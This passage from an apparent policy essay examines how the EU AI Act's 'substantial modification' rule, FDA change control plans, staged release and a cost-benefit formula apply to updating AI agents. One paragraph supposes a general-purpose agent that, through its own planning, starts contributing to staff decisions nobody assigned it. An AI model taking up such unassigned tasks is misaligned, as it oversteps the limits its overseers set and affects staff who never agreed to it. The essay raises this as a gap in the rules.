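The two sides disagree less than it may seem, because they are mostly discussing different uses of levels. Endsley and Wickens make a good case that a designer should compare levels before building a system, because the comparison draws attention to effects on people that she might otherwise overlook. The Defense Science Board was concerned with buying complicated systems and running them for years. Its objection also applies to a regulator who wants to base lasting duties on a system's level. The defenders' evidence is about the average effects of more automation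 and doesn't justify relying on a rating after the system has changed.

### "Substantial modification" in the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment of a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into use, and again after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

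Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a new operating system or software architecture may require a new assessment. The recital exempts changes that result from a system's continued learning after release if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them in the first assessment. Under myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, the provider must also describe these changes in the technical documentation. A substantial modification requires a new assessment even if only the current deployer will use the modified system. For a benefits system, the provider performs this assessment itself, without an outside body.

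CERRE considers changes an employer might make to a system that ranks job applicants. If the employer starts using it on existing staff, feeds it their attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the employer applies the system to all its vacancies instead of only junior ones, retrains it each year on recent applications, or lowers the shortlist's cut-off through the vendor's own settings. Each change could alter the risk without changing the software's basic design.

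Whether a change requires a new assessment often depends on how the provider wrote its first one. A provider that anticipates many changes does more work at the start and has fewer assessments to repeat. This is reasonable if it has tested the changes. But a provider could write "we will regularly install improved models" and then argue that it had planned every later model. A regulator should reject such a plan, because nobody can assess a model that does not exist yet. A plan that specified the tests each new model had to pass would be easier to accept.

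The rule is hard to apply to general-purpose systems. A chat assistant sold for general office work usually has no conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline to compare later versions with. However, an organisation that uses such a tool for a high-risk purpose, or builds an agent for one, can become a provider itself, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. If the benefits agency built its own claims agent on a general-purpose model, it would have to make the first assessment. It would then have to check whether the agent still complied each time the developer released a new version of the model, though it might know little about what the developer had changed.

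An agent might also take up a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. CERRE considers a general-purpose agent with access to a company's internal systems that, through its own planning, begins to contribute to decisions about staff. The Act's test is whether someone changed the system's purpose, and in this case no person made that choice. On a related problem, the Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as a single system if their coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox. This makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a system up, but it doesn't settle who must test the combination after one part changes.

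The definition does not cover growing trust among users, because the system itself has not changed. The agency would still have to monitor the system and support its overseers, but the system would not need a new conformity assessment when officials stopped reading.

### Planned changes and staged release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed way of handling planned changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device application. The plan describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, and in December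 2024 the agency published final guidance on them for AI software.

For example, the maker of software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans could plan to retrain it on new scans every six months. The plan might forbid releasing any version that finds fewer than 90 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. This works because the software has one task, the right answers are known, and the manufacturer controls the model. The FDA advises manufacturers to include in a plan only specific changes that they can verify.

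A similar plan could work for the benefits agent even if its model came from another company. Before switching models, the agency could run the new one on 2,000 old claims that experienced officials had decided carefully. If it got 20 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 1.5 per cent. The test would show whether the new model was much worse than the old one, but not whether it was slightly worse. It would also provide little evidence of how the agent behaves with live tools. Nobody could write a representative test for an assistant that employees use for anything they like, because nobody knows what they will ask it to do.

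Staged release requires less foresight. The organisation starts by giving the system a small share of the work or supervising it closely, and extends its freedom as evidence accumulates. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages. An agent first only advises, then plans and works jointly with people, then acts alone on limited tasks under human review, and finally acts more freely within policies that people can audit. An agent should advance because it has been reliable in practice, and the organisation should be able to return to an earlier arrangement. The paper illustrates the framework with an agent that answers customers' emails, but this example does not test whether the approach works.

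If the benefits agency gave a new model 5 per cent of its claims for a month, the model would decide about 167 of them. At an error rate of 1 per cent it would make one or two mistakes, and at 2 per cent three or four. A month is therefore long enough to discover that the new model refuses every claim from one hospital, but too short to tell whether its error rate has doubled. If the provider replaces the model every three months, the agency may never collect enough evidence about any single version. The agency also can't go back to a model the provider has withdrawn, so it should secure continued access to earlier versions in the contract.

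An agent's good record applies to the version that produced it, so the approach of Cheng and colleagues would be risky for a frequently updated agent if each new model were given the same freedom as the last. The agency could instead move the agent back a stage whenever the model changed, and let it advance quickly if the tests and the first live claims went well. Officials would probably find this tedious, and an agent updated every few weeks would never leave the early stages. The agency should then either ask the provider for fewer updates or accept that the agent will need closer supervision.

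A change review would also cover what the other methods miss. It could begin whenever someone replaced the model, added a tool, widened a permission or let the agent store new kinds of information. It could also begin when measurements changed, for example if the agent asked half as many questions as before, or if officials spent 40 seconds on a refusal that used to take them ten minutes. Of the methods discussed here, only such measurements would detect growing trust, and they work equally well whether or not the agent has a narrow purpose. However, they don't show how much human review the agency needs after the change.

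### When human review is worth its cost

A simple rule can help with that. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches the error in time, and *k* the cost of a review. Review pays if

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

Suppose a company's agent orders supplies. Two per cent of its orders are wrong, a wrong order costs $500, a reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors, and each review costs $4. A review saves an average of 0.02 × $500 × 0.6 = $6, which is more than it costs. The provider then installs a better model, and only 0.5 per cent of orders are wrong. A review now saves only $1.50, so the company would save money by stopping reviews. Later the company gives the agent a tool that lets it sign longer contracts, which raises the loss from a wrong order to $5,000. A review then saves $15, which is again more than it costs.

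| Situation | Orders that are wrong | Loss per wrong order | Errors caught | Value of a review | Does it pay at $4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 2% | $500 | 60% | $6 | Yes |
| Better model | 0.5% | $500 | 60% | $1.50 | No |
| Better model with the new tool | 0.5% | $5,000 | 60% | $15 | Yes |
| Original agent, but the reviewer has become careless | 2% | $500 | 20% | $2 | No |

The agent could have the same level of autonomy in all four rows. A company that had tied its reviews to that level would have either continued useless reviews after the model improved, or stopped them and then failed to resume them when the tool arrived.

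In the last row, a company that followed the rule literally would stop reviewing orders because its reviewer had become careless. Giving her fewer orders or better information may be much cheaper, since each review would be worth $6 again if her catch rate returned to 60 per cent. The rule also leaves out the cost of correct orders that she wrongly changes, which would have to be subtracted from the value of a review.

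The rule can't be used to decide questions of rights. If the law entitles a claimant to a human decision, the agency can't deny her one because the review is worth only $1.50. The loss in the formula may also fall on someone other than the agency. If a claimant loses her home after a wrongful refusal, she bears most of the loss, and an agency that counted only its own expenses would set *L* far too low.

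The rule also leaves out correlated errors. Suppose the agent places 1,000 orders a day, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of a $500 mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the company loses about $2,500 every day. If instead a faulty update makes every order wrong on one day in 200, the average loss is the same, but it comes as a single loss of $500,000. Under the rule, the company should not review orders in either case. Yet checking ten of the first orders each morning would cost only $40 and would very probably reveal the faulty update, provided that the reviewer had an independent 60 per cent chance of recognising each mistake. She could then stop the agent before it placed most of the day's orders.

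Finally, the company has to know the probabilities, and an update makes its old estimates unreliable. With a loss of $500, review costs more than it saves when fewer than about 1.3 per cent of orders are wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that the new model is below that rate, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors would have to check about 375 orders and find no mistakes. With a loss of $5,000, the threshold is ten times lower and she would have to check about 3,750. At 20 reviews a day, 375 checks would take just under four weeks and 3,750 about nine months. A company whose provider replaces the model every three months would never finish the 3,750 checks, so it would have to keep reviewing the large contracts.
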